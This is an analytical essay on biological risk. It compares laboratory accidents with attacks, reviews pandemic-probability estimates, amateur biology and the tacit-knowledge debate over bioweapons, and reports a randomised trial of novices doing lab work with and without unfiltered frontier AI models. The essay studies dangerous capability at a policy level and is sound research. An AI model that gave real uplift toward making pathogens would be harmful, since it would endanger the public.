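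The list is also uneven. By my count of its entries, 28 of the 71 date from 2003 to 2006, the years for which a campaign group, the Sunshine Project, requested safety records from American universities. About 50 of the 71 happened in the United States. The requests surely explain much of the cluster, though research on dangerous pathogens also expanded in the country after 2001 and may have caused more accidents. A separate review of the medical literature had found only three of the 71 events.

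An anonymous survey in Belgium gives some idea of how many laboratory infections go unreported. According to Manheim and Lewis, the public record contained three infections in the country, and the survey found another 74 to 95, or roughly 25 to 30 unreported infections for each reported one. Between 19 and 26 of the unreported infections involved pathogens in the second-highest risk class. The survey covered hospital laboratories as well as research laboratories, and the ratio could be quite different elsewhere.

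The surviving record is also biased. In the World Bank chapter *Biosafety and Biosecurity*, Williams, Lewis and colleagues argue that it overrepresents accidents of moderate severity. Trivial infections may go unnoticed, while those responsible for a large outbreak have a strong reason to hide their part in it. Accidents are also more likely to be recorded if they happen in open countries or involve pathogens so unusual that a natural infection would be hard to believe.

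### Sverdlovsk and the 1977 influenza

In April 1979, a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax into the air after staff failed to replace a filter. Williams and colleagues cite at least 68 deaths, and Manheim and Lewis cite more than 100. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992. As with the anthrax letters, the illness did not spread beyond those exposed to the spores.

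Other weapons programmes had accidents too. A review of medical records from the American programme found 423 infections among workers between 1943 and 1969, three of them fatal. None started an epidemic. The accident that came closest to starting one was in 1971, when a Soviet smallpox test on an island in the Aral Sea infected people on a nearby ship. Ten people caught the disease and three died. The authorities quarantined thousands of people and vaccinated about 50,000 to stop the outbreak. They could do so because a vaccine already existed and the government was willing to shut a city.

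The 1977 influenza spread much further. The virus closely resembled one that had circulated around 1950 and then disappeared. Influenza viruses change constantly, so a strain that had been circulating in people or animals for those 27 years should have looked quite different. Most likely, it had been stored in a freezer. It infected millions of people around the world, mostly those too young to have been exposed to related strains, and usually caused only mild illness. Estimates of deaths vary widely, but a commonly cited figure is 700,000.

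Manheim and Lewis consider it nearly certain that human action reintroduced the virus, but how it happened is less clear. The virus might have escaped from a laboratory or come from an insufficiently weakened live vaccine, and they do not rule out deliberate release. Williams and colleagues treat an accident or an escape from a vaccine trial as the leading explanations. Chinese and Soviet virologists denied a laboratory escape at the time, and many Western scientists avoided the subject for fear of losing their cooperation.

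If the estimate of 700,000 deaths is roughly correct, this is the clearest case of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people, and it was probably an accident. It is therefore the best historical evidence for the argument that accidents matter more than attacks. But the suspected sources, a vaccine trial and a government laboratory, were both run by professionals, while most versions of that argument feature a careless amateur.

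In 2004 and 2005, a company making test kits came close to causing another influenza pandemic when it sent thousands of laboratories around the world a strain from the 1957 pandemic instead of a harmless one. Nobody is known to have caught the virus. In 2019, a veterinary vaccine factory in the Chinese city of Lanzhou leaked bacteria that infected more than 10,000 people, though officials reported no deaths.

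### Where the findings on COVID-19 stand

The origin of COVID-19 matters more to this comparison than any other open question about the past, and official bodies still disagree about it.

According to the World Health Organization, its advisory group of 27 scientists reported in June 2025 that the weight of the available evidence suggests the COVID-19 virus spread to people from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. Twenty-three of the group's original members restated that conclusion in the *Nature* article *COVID's origins*, adding that certainty requires more data. The group considered deliberate manipulation of the virus largely unsupported, Health Policy Watch reports.

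It could not rule out a laboratory accident. China had not supplied hundreds of viral sequences from early patients, or details about the animals sold in Wuhan's markets and the safety conditions in its laboratories. CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring* reports that other governments had not shared their intelligence files either.

US government bodies have disagreed about where the COVID-19 virus came from. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) states as fact that it came from a laboratory. In June 2026, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published a large set of documents, listed in its *Document Index* (2026). One of them, a May 2020 assessment from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, gave equal weight to a laboratory origin and a natural one, according to IANS (2026). The South Asian Herald notes that the intelligence agencies had long been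 divided and that the release came with no new consensus among them.

Investigations into the origins of COVID-19 continue. A Senate committee was still holding hearings in July, including one covered in *Fauci invokes the Fifth Amendment at Senate hearing on COVID-19 pandemic origins* (Boggs, 2026). *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (Kamb, 2026), published by a campaign group, reports that in November a retired CIA officer disputed the intelligence office's claim that it could not release more records.

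Most experts seem to favour a natural origin. In a 2024 survey that Williams and colleagues cite, about a fifth of the experts surveyed thought another origin was more likely than not.

Even a small probability that a laboratory accident caused the pandemic adds many expected deaths to the accident record. With about 15 million excess deaths, a 10% probability gives 1.5 million expected deaths, which is twice the usual figure for the 1977 influenza and far more than all known biological attacks since the Second World War have caused. A 1% probability gives 150,000. The historical comparison between accidents and attacks therefore depends heavily on this probability, which the released documents have not settled.

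### How accident rates become pandemic probabilities

To estimate future risk, analysts usually start with small accidents, because there are enough of them to count. They estimate how often laboratory workers are infected, then multiply by the chance that an infected worker starts a pandemic and by the likely number of deaths.

Klotz, in *The Potential Pandemic Influenza Research Enterprise*, applies this method to laboratories that make dangerous influenza viruses more transmissible between mammals or work with past pandemic strains. From published papers he identified at least 14 such institutions worldwide. He counts a "community release" whenever a worker catches something and the infection goes undetected or unreported, so that the worker may carry it home. If p is the chance of this at one institution in one year, the chance of at least one release from 14 institutions in five years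 (70 institution-years) is:

1 − (1 − p)⁷⁰

Klotz takes p from two American sources. One is the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates work on a government list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. The other is a set of 187 incident reports to the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

| | Select agent records, 2003–2017 | NIH reports, 2004–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected or unreported infections | 10 to 14 | 13 |
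| Institution-years | 4,067 | 458 to 812 |
| Chance per institution per year | 0.25% to 0.34% | 1.6% to 2.8% |
| Chance of at least one release in five years | 16% to 21% | 68% to 87% |

The number of infections is almost the same in both columns, so the difference in rates comes from the institution-years, which are much less certain for the NIH reports. Institutions reported to NIH only sporadically, so Klotz had to guess how long each had been at risk. For his higher figure, he counted from each institution's first report. Many of those first reports were about the infections themselves, so this method leaves out earlier, uneventful years and makes the rate look too high. Counting from 2004 for every institution gives the lower figure of 1.6%, still about five times the rate in the select agent records.

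Some of the remaining gap may be real. The FBI helps enforce the select agent rules, so people who work with those agents may take more care, while people who work with less dangerous microbes may be less careful. Four of the 13 NIH infections were latent infections with tuberculosis, which spreads through the air and may be easier to catch in a laboratory than most listed agents. Klotz calls the gap a mystery and uses the lower rate for his main results, though he thinks the higher one deserves attention.

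His term "community release" can mislead, because in the select agent records it mostly refers to a worker who caught a bacterial infection that seldom passes between people. None of these infections caused an epidemic, so the chance of an outbreak is much lower than the 16% chance of a release.

Klotz cites models in which an escaped influenza virus has a 5% to 40% chance of starting a pandemic, and he uses 15%. This produces the 2.37% chance of a pandemic in five years that he gave to Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk*. That estimate is slightly low under his own assumptions, because it allows for only one release. If each release has a separate 15% chance of starting a pandemic, the select agent rate gives a risk of about 2.6% and the NIH rates give 15% to 26%.

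Klotz also estimates the expected deaths from a single laboratory in a single year: 109 if the virus is about as deadly as seasonal influenza, and 8,700 if it resembles the 1918 strain. For 14 laboratories, that would be about 1,500 to 122,000 deaths a year. GovAI's central estimate for all lone attackers, without further help from AI, was 2,000. On these numbers, a small group of well-run laboratories could cause more expected deaths than all lone attackers combined.

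I would not put much weight on that result because, as Klotz says, nobody knows how well these viruses would spread among humans or how deadly they would be. A virus that passes between laboratory animals might die out after a few human cases, in which case the true figure would be close to zero.

Other estimates vary enormously:

- Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby, two infectious disease specialists, put the risk at 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory per year. For 14 laboratories, that means a pandemic every 70 to 700 years.
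- Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm working for the US government, expected an infection at an American influenza or coronavirus laboratory every three to 8.5 years, with about a one in 250 chance that it would lead to a pandemic. That works out at one pandemic every 750 to 2,100 years.
- Ron Fouchier, whose own laboratory had altered a bird flu virus, argued that Lipsitch and Inglesby had ignored important safety measures. He expected an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years.

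Fouchier's figure is very hard to believe when SARS alone has escaped from laboratories at least five times. Klotz and Gryphon disagree mostly about what happens after an infection. Klotz estimates a 15% chance that an infection starts a pandemic, while Gryphon estimates 0.4%. The two estimates are not quite comparable, because Klotz counts only infections that nobody detected or reported in time.

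The SARS escapes provide a weak test of Klotz's figures. Reflective Disequilibrium counts six escapes, none of which started an international epidemic. If each had an independent 15% chance of starting one, there would be a 38% chance that none did. If each had a 40% chance, that would fall to 5%. The record is therefore compatible with Klotz's middle figure but counts against his highest one, at least for a disease like SARS, which is easier to contain than influenza.

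Rocco Casagrande, who co-founded Gryphon and worked on its report, told Undark that estimating absolute risk was a bad idea because there is too little data on human error. He thought the report was more useful for showing which experiments are riskier than others. But Klotz thought there was enough data for a specific estimate.

### Why haven't accidents caused more pandemics?

Carl Shulman, who writes Reflective Disequilibrium, noticed that accident rates like these seem to predict far too many disasters. At one American government institute, workers had three accidental infections in 634,500 hours in high-containment laboratories, or about one per 100 years of full-time work. At that rate, the Soviet weapons programme, which employed perhaps 10,000 scientists and 50,000 people in all, would have had between 2,000 and 10,000 infections over 20 years.

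Suppose there were only 2,000, and only 5% of them spread widely. That would still mean 100 pandemics from one country's programme.

The rate is uncertain because it is based on only three infections. By chance alone, the true rate could be a fifth as high or nearly three times as high. That uncertainty is far too small to explain why the expected pandemics did not happen, and Soviet safety was probably worse than American safety. A former senior official in the Soviet programme, whose memoir is not always reliable, believed that dozens of staff had died in accidents, perhaps more than 100.

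Shulman's answer, mentioned earlier, is that the infections happened but almost none of the programme's agents could sustain an epidemic among people.

I find this convincing, within limits. It fits the record of the American programme, which had hundreds of infections and no epidemics. It also exposes a weakness in estimates like Klotz's, which apply an accident rate from laboratories that mostly handle one kind of pathogen to laboratories that handle another. People might be more careful with a virus that could start a pandemic, or the virus might be easier to catch.

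According to one theory, the 1977 influenza pandemic came from weapons-related research. If so, such programmes have caused one pandemic rather than none.

Shulman also argues that if a large secret programme had succeeded in making pandemic weapons in recent decades, one of them would probably have escaped by now. The absence of any visible engineered pandemic is therefore some evidence that no such programme exists. The argument is weaker for small programmes. At the American rate, a site with 50 staff would average only one infection every two years, and might go a long time without a serious leak.

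### What amateurs have done

Amateur biology is still a small movement. A directory connected to DIYbio.org lists 64 community laboratories and more than 30 active groups worldwide, though it is probably incomplete. The United States has the most developed scene. Britain's scene peaked in about 2016 or 2017, and several of its community laboratories have since closed.

The best-known survey of do-it-yourself biologists, *Seven Myths and Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* (2013) by Daniel Grushkin, Todd Kuiken and Piers Millett, had 359 respondents. It found that 92% worked in shared spaces at least some of the time, contrary to the stereotype of amateurs working alone at home. Most were still learning basic techniques. Other surveys have found that many do-it-yourself biologists hold advanced degrees in science, so "amateur" often refers to where people work rather than how much they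 know.

These surveys are likely to underrepresent people who do reckless experiments alone, since they have little reason to reply. Hobbyists who answer questionnaires tend to be the sociable ones.

Amateur biology groups in Europe and North America wrote codes of ethics in 2011 that commit members to safety and peaceful purposes. Volunteers later set up a service where amateurs could ask biosafety professionals questions, and community laboratories produced a shared safety handbook. None of these measures is legally binding. A community laboratory can refuse entry to a person who breaks its rules, but it can't do much about what they do at home.

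The known incidents involving amateurs are mostly minor. In 2004, the FBI investigated Steve Kurtz, an American artist, after police saw biological equipment in his house. The bacteria were harmless, and a judge eventually dismissed the remaining charges, which were for fraud. In 2017, German authorities found disease-causing bacteria in a mail-order gene-editing kit that should have contained only a harmless strain. European health officials judged the risk to users to be low. The supplier seems to have made the mistake, but a hobbyist using the kit could have handled a pathogen without knowing it.

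Some biohackers have injected themselves with home-made gene therapies or unapproved drugs. That can be dangerous for them, but the drugs cannot spread to anyone else.

The unlicensed laboratory in Reedley, California, is a more worrying case. In late 2022, a city code inspector noticed a garden hose running into a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside, people were making medical test kits, and officials found about 1,000 mice and many containers of biological material, some labelled with the names of dangerous pathogens. According to a congressional investigation, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did not test the contents, so nobody knows whether all the labels were accurate. Prosecutors charged the operator with offences connected to the test kits, not with making a weapon.

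The Reedley laboratory was a business, though it often comes up in discussions of amateur biology. It had employees, stock and customers, and its operator seems to have been avoiding regulation to make money. The case is probably better evidence about badly run companies than about hobbyists. It also shows that a sizeable laboratory can operate in an American town without health officials knowing. In 2026, the authorities found another suspected illegal laboratory, this time in a house in Las Vegas.

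No amateur biologist is known to have caused an outbreak, and nobody has traced one to Reedley or Las Vegas.

### Comparing the groups by exposure

Amateurs have also done far less of the work that could cause an accident, so their record doesn't show that they are safer than professionals.

If 2,000 hobbyists each spent two hours a week at the bench, together they would do about 100 full-time years of work annually. At the American institute's rate, they would have one infection a year, compared with 100 among the Soviet programme's 10,000 scientists. This comparison assumes that hobbyists handle equally dangerous microbes, which they almost never do. Amateurs could be ten times as careless as professionals and still have far fewer serious accidents.

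The same problem arises if we count laboratories instead of hours. If all 64 community laboratories in the directory had been open for ten years, worked with listed pathogens and had the lower of Klotz's accident rates, we would expect about 1.6 undetected infections among them, with a one in five chance of none. Most infections don't start outbreaks, so a decade without an amateur outbreak is about what we should expect whether amateurs are careful or not.

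Professional laboratories are becoming more numerous. Williams and colleagues report about 69 maximum-containment laboratories in operation or under construction in 2022, up from a handful in the 1980s, and at least 460 at the levels just below. For now, these are the laboratories where an accident could involve a pathogen that could spread worldwide. The risk from amateurs depends mainly on whether they begin to handle such pathogens, and less on how careful they are.

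Under-reporting affects the two groups differently. Professionals have reason to hide accidents because they may lose funding or their jobs. But their employers often keep logs, and some employers test their workers' blood, which has revealed infections the workers never noticed. In recent American records, only about 1% of possible releases led to an infection, and a growing share of those infections caused no symptoms. An amateur with a symptomless infection would probably never find out. If he did fall ill, he might not tell his doctor what he had been working on.

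A large outbreak would be easier to notice but not necessarily easier to trace. Investigators eventually traced the Sverdlovsk outbreak to a military plant because the victims had lived or worked downwind of it, and they recognised the 1977 virus because scientists had kept samples from around 1950. An outbreak that began in an unregistered home laboratory might leave neither kind of clue, especially if it involved a common natural microbe.

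## Studies of laboratory skill and cost

The danger from amateurs and malicious novices depends on how hard it is for an untrained person to obtain something that could spread. Analysts have argued about this since the early 2000s. Some point to cheaper DNA, published research and companies that do part of the work for a fee. Others reply that biology depends on practical skill, which nobody can buy or download. Each side is right about some of the work, and they disagree mainly about which parts an attacker or a careless beginner would need.

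### What tacit knowledge is

The philosopher Michael Polanyi described tacit knowledge with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". Revill and Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, apply a scheme by the sociologist Harry Collins that divides it into three kinds:

- Weak tacit knowledge is what people could write down but haven't, because they are unable or unwilling to, or find it impractical.
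- Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, like riding a bicycle. A learner has to practise it, however good the instructions are.
- Communal tacit knowledge comes from specialists in different fields working together. The team holds it, and no member could carry all of it to another laboratory.

In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, gave an example from physics of a technique that was quick to explain but took practice to use well. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported such high measurements of sapphire quality that Western colleagues suspected them of making the numbers up. After the Soviet Union collapsed, one of the Soviet scientists visited a British laboratory and showed his hosts the technique, which was to grease a thread with oil from human skin instead of animal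 fat. The hosts then needed about a year to match his results.

Scholars disagree about whether biology depends on tacit knowledge more than other fields do. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* describes a study of Aum Shinrikyo which suggested that biological weapons require more of it than chemical weapons do. The paper also notes that Collins finds tacit knowledge even in the use of bread machines, although they come with a manual.

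New technology probably erodes some kinds of tacit knowledge faster than others. Revill and Jefferson argue that changes in information and communications technology have already eroded parts of it. A video or a chatbot can pass on an unwritten trick, but the learner still has to practise, and neither tool can replace an experienced team.

### What former weapons scientists said

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and her colleague Kathleen Vogel have done much of the research on tacit knowledge in weapons programmes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and a colleague interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists, technicians and managers for an oral history. She also spent two years doing fieldwork in Kazakhstan and compared the American, Soviet, Iraqi, South African and Aum programmes. A set of reviews of her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015) describes these methods (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016,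 *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*). In the book, she concluded that even heavy spending rarely achieved what a programme's backers expected.

Civilian expertise helped the Soviet and American weapons programmes less than one might expect. The Soviet government recruited leading virologists for a new virus institute in the 1970s, and they needed about five years to learn weapons work even with experienced weapons scientists teaching them. American scientists, who had no predecessors to learn from, told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that it took them about two decades to feel they knew enough.

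Written instructions were not enough to reproduce a weapon at a new site either. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes a plant in Kazakhstan that received samples and extensive instructions for an anthrax weapon designed in Russia. The plant took five years to produce it. The designers had to come and work beside the plant's staff, and the result still differed from the original. Vogel's *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* reached a similar conclusion about a production site in Kazakhstan, but this may well have been the same plant, so the two studies may not be independent evidence.

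In an interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet scientist whether terrorists could make a biological weapon, and he said it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the stages in order. At each one he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know, and by the end he had changed his mind. Former American scientists she interviewed changed their minds in the same way.

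She takes this as a sign that experts underestimate difficulties they mastered long ago, which is plausible. But people asked to list obstacles will find some, and a plan usually sounds less likely to work once someone breaks it into parts. The second answer was more considered than the first, but it was still an opinion about what strangers could do.

After the Soviet collapse, Western governments paid weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes so that they would not take their skills to other countries. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley at first thought this was sensible. She later concluded that the policy could backfire where the important knowledge was shared among a team, because keeping the team together on similar work also preserved its weapons expertise.

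### Five "myths" about easy biology

*Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, the 2014 paper by Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, applies this research to synthetic biology. It challenges five assumptions that the three social scientists had repeatedly encountered in policy discussions.

| Assumption | Their reply |
|---|---|
| Synthetic biology removes the need for skill | Professional laboratories still struggle with it, and new methods need new skills |
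| Amateur biology could equip terrorists | Trained biologists do most of the sophisticated amateur work, and many community laboratories control access |
| Cheaper DNA makes dangerous agents easy to create | DNA is only a starting point, and the rest takes expertise and equipment |
| Terrorists could design radically new pathogens | In the best-known experiments, the researchers had not designed the trait that caused alarm |
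| Terrorists want biological weapons in order to kill on a large scale | Past attacks were small, and a pathogen is not yet a weapon |

They use "myth" to mean a misleading assumption, and they say plainly that there is some threat. They compare synthetic biology to aircraft engineering. Manufacturers assemble planes from standard parts, but having standard parts does not enable a member of the public to build and fly one.

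Their last reply is the weakest, because they list Aum among three groups or individuals whose attacks were meant to cause panic and disruption more than many deaths. That description fits the Rajneeshees, but Aum's leader hoped to start a war, and the group's biological attacks did little harm only because they failed.

Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris say the argument persists because the experts involved benefit from it. Synthetic biologists attract money by promising to make biology easy, and security experts, alarmed by that promise, attract money by warning about it. They add that social scientists like themselves have an interest in stressing how complicated everything is, since that creates a need for their expertise.

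### The case that the barriers are falling

In 2002, a team led by Eckard Wimmer announced that it had made infectious poliovirus without using any natural virus. Three years later, a team that included staff from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reconstructed the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. Both projects have been central to the policy debate ever since.

Many experts saw them as a warning. A 2007 report funded by the J. Craig Venter Institute said that such work was still difficult, but predicted that within ten years making almost any disease-causing virus might be easier than obtaining it in other ways. Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye, political scientists who worked with synthetic biologists, described the field in 2009 as "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". China's delegation to a 2011 review of the Biological Weapons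 Convention claimed that some individuals could already make deadly viruses.

Vogel drew nearly the opposite lesson from the poliovirus work. She interviewed the team and found that an important part of the experiment relied on craft skill that the published account did not convey. In the podcast, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a visiting researcher who spent about a year in the New York laboratory learning one technique. He mastered it there but could not repeat it after he went home to Belgium.

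Both readings go beyond the evidence from the projects. The projects showed that well-equipped specialists could rebuild a virus, which nobody now disputes, but not who else could. One visitor's failure also doesn't show that most trained people would fail. But a published success may matter even if it teaches no technique. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that scientists persist through repeated failure when they know that a result is possible, and the same could be true of people who intend harm.

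The price of made-to-order DNA fell greatly over the two decades to 2014, when it was about 30 cents for each base pair, or "letter", of the sequence. A piece 1,000 letters long would have cost about $300. But the price had barely changed since 2008, and Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris cite several specialists who doubted that investment would lower it much further. Prices from 2008 to 2014 are poor evidence of prices now. Sequencing, or reading DNA, has also become cheaper, although a large job could still cost up to $10,000 in 2018.

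Cheaper supplies most help people who have the skill but not the money. They would have made little difference to Aum, which was rich. They also ease only one step of the risk chain, and perhaps not the hardest.

Services and kits support the view that technology is making biological attacks easier better than lower costs alone do, because they can replace skill as well as save money. Someone who orders DNA doesn't need to know how to make it, since the supplier's staff have the tacit knowledge. However, the supplier also gets a chance to check the order, which a person who made the DNA alone would avoid.

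Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that new tools create new problems, which take new expertise to solve, according to George Mason University (2024), where she teaches. In *Anticipating emerging biotechnology threats*, Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2018) make this case about the gene-editing method CRISPR. They cite a 2016 poll of 1,500 scientists, 70% of whom had failed to reproduce someone else's experiment. In one dispute, two cancer laboratories could not work out by email or phone why their results differed. When the scientists worked side by side, they discovered that one group stirred its cells gently and the other shook them hard.

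The poll is good evidence that written methods leave things out, though some of the failures may have happened because the original result was wrong. But it concerns research at the edge of what is known, and methods usually become more dependable as they age. Companies sell the dependable ones. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris report that synthetic biologists at their own workshop accepted that standardisation reduces the need for craft skill in some parts of production.

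### SecureBio's reply

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, published by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio in October 2026, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues argue against the idea that lack of skill protects the public. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they argue that critics use “tacit knowledge” to refer to very different abilities. They say a beginner can learn basic manual skills in days with supervision, or in weeks without it, while learning to carry out longer pieces of work reliably takes weeks to months. Expert judgement, such as diagnosing an undocumented failure, takes years to develop.

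They argue that treating these abilities as one makes the barrier look higher than it is. They accept that expert judgement is an obstacle for novices, but a skill that takes years to learn protects the public only if an attacker needs it.

The difference between weeks and years could matter a great deal. On GovAI's assumption about how quickly would-be attackers give up, the share who would last T years, for projects of more than a month or so, is roughly:

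8% ÷ T

About 70% would persist for six weeks, but fewer than 2% for five years. The assumption is rough, and the real difference would be smaller because learning is only part of any project. Even so, disagreement about training times could change estimates of the number of capable attackers by a factor of ten or more.

Jia and colleagues support their claim with the number of people who already have basic skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, an international competition to engineer biological systems. These figures show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but they are weaker evidence of how quickly someone could learn it alone, since a degree takes years and comes with teachers, equipment and classmates.

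The sceptics also use iGEM as evidence. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris cite researchers who followed several teams and saw experiments fail repeatedly, senior staff guide the teams closely and trained biologists do most of the bench work. One student hoped to gain laboratory experience but gave up after a few weeks because there was no time to learn the basics. That fieldwork is more than a decade old. It also fits SecureBio's timetable better than it first appears to, because a student who ran out of time in a short project might have managed with a few more months.

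Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had already objected to definitions that reduce tacit knowledge to a set of tips that better tools can put into words. She argues that some of it is unconscious and that no single person can have all of it. She also argues that beginners can't tell whether a chatbot's advice is correct, and that even perfect advice would not give them skill at the bench. The first problem shrinks as AI models make fewer mistakes, but beginners would still need practice at the bench, which patient advice might shorten.

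Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and SecureBio disagree partly because they consider different goals. She asks what it takes to develop, produce and deliver a weapon, while SecureBio asks whether a non-expert could complete the laboratory work needed to produce a pathogen. Both could be right, since a lone novice might have almost no chance of building what the Soviet Union built but still be able to learn more than her account suggests.

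### How far each kind of evidence goes

Programme histories and interviews are the best evidence about why large projects stall. They show that money, documents and trained staff were not enough, and they reveal problems that cost estimates would miss. However, their subjects were mostly government employees trying to meet military requirements with the technology of the 1940s to the 1980s. Nobody in those programmes could order DNA by post or ask an AI model for help. The histories therefore show that the barriers were high at the time, but not how much has changed since.

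Anyone can check cost curves, and they stay current if someone updates them, but they measure only what supplies cost, not what a buyer can do with them.

SecureBio's scientists know how long their own students take to learn a technique. Those students chose to study science, had help when they got stuck and worked in laboratories that were already running. An isolated novice has none of these advantages, and teachers never see the people who gave up before starting. Researchers have to test novices in a laboratory to find out what they can do, and have begun to do so in recent trials.

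For now, the sceptics have the stronger case about reliable weapons. Their evidence covers several countries and decades, and no successful non-state programme contradicts it. SecureBio has the stronger case about the term "tacit knowledge". Anyone who says that tacit knowledge will stop novices should specify which knowledge, what it would stop them from doing and for how long.

### Accidents do not require a working weapon

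The political scientist Jacques Hymans, a reviewer in the roundtable, complained that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley never made clear in her book when a programme had succeeded. He pointed to the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979, which might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town. By her account, the Soviet Union only began large-scale testing of its anthrax weapon years later. Hymans did not find it reassuring that a programme could come so close to killing so many people without producing a proper weapon.

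In her reply, also published by Eden and colleagues, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley cited a footnote that defines a working weapon as one that can cause mass casualties when delivered. By that definition, the American and Soviet programmes succeeded, although their armed forces were dissatisfied. The other three programmes failed. The definition largely settles the earlier confusion about whether the United States ever had a working weapon. She added that Sverdlovsk was an accident and that an agent alone is not a weapon.

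She is right about the definition, but Hymans's point matters more for who could cause a catastrophe. Many of the difficulties she documents arise after a programme has a dangerous agent, when it tries to produce the agent in quantity, keep it stable and deliver it to a target. An accident can happen before the programme attempts any of these steps.

The Sverdlovsk leak came from a military plant with specialist staff, so it does not show that a novice could produce something dangerous. Most beginners would never have anything dangerous to release, and the few who did would also need tacit knowledge to work safely. If SecureBio's timetable is right, a beginner could learn routine tasks within weeks or months and still be years away from recognising an unfamiliar problem before it led to an infection.

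## Trials of novices with and without AI

Until recently, hardly anyone had tested on a useful scale how quickly beginners learn laboratory work. Most studies of whether AI helps beginners asked them to look things up or write plans, and the few that included hands-on work were short or had at most ten participants. A much larger trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. It mainly tested whether AI models help novices, but it also produced the best figures so far on how novices do without AI.

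### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that tests what AI can do in biology, recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. About four in five were undergraduates. Half came from biological fields, a third from other sciences or engineering, and the rest from the humanities and other subjects. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial's design and results. Luca Righetti, who wrote GovAI's report on lone attackers, was one of its senior authors.

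The trial randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These versions of the models lacked the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI before being assigned to a group.

The participants then worked on their own for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, a total of 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. They tried to master five standard laboratory skills, three of which formed a core sequence. Together the five skills served as a proxy for making a virus, but the materials could not cause disease. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

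Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well by chance about three times in four.

AI may have helped with parts of the work. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five skills. The clearest gain was in a skill that depends on careful handling. In the AI group, 68.8% mastered it, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, and AI users did so about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and the P value fell to 0.025.

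That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Hong and colleagues tested four skills separately, so even if AI were useless, there would be about a 10% chance of at least one P value that low. Leaving out the people who dropped out can also make the randomly assigned groups less comparable.

People normally learn this skill from a mentor, so Hong and colleagues had expected novices to find it difficult, yet more than half of those with only the internet taught themselves. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Beginners can evidently learn some tacit knowledge from videos, which supports SecureBio's claim that people can learn basic manual skills in weeks. But over 90% of the same novices failed to complete the core sequence, which fits the sceptics' view that a project is much harder than its easiest parts.

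### The trouble with nine completions

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. The actual rates were far lower, which surprised most of the specialists and superforecasters surveyed for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* by Parry, Williams and colleagues.

With only nine completions in all, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The internet group had five completions, so the AI group would have needed 13, a success rate about two and a half times as high, for the difference to be statistically significant. According to Hong and colleagues, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the sequence, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

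A further analysis combined the results for all five skills in a single statistical model. It was chosen after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. It suggests that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it, although the model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helped at least slightly.

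The same model that gives 1.42 puts the gain for the whole core sequence at only 1.32. Treating 1.42 as the gain at each step of a risk chain and multiplying it across the three core skills would overstate the gain at 2.9. The two results probably differ partly because the steps are not independent. The AI group also did slightly worse than the internet group at finishing one of the three.

The trial gives a clearer estimate of AI's effect in percentage points than as a ratio. A standard calculation for small samples puts the effect on the share of participants completing the core sequence between a loss of about 10 percentage points and a gain of about 7. GovAI's AI scenario assumed that AI would enable an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus. The models of mid-2025 probably did not give people that much help, at least those who put in four weeks' work. Active Site's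 *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly concludes that the results give some confidence that there was no large effect.

Neither group's success rate measures how many novices could make a virus in real life. An attacker would have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, combine the separate skills into one project and avoid notice, and the trial included none of this. However, an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, study at home and ask other people for advice, which the trial's rules did not allow.

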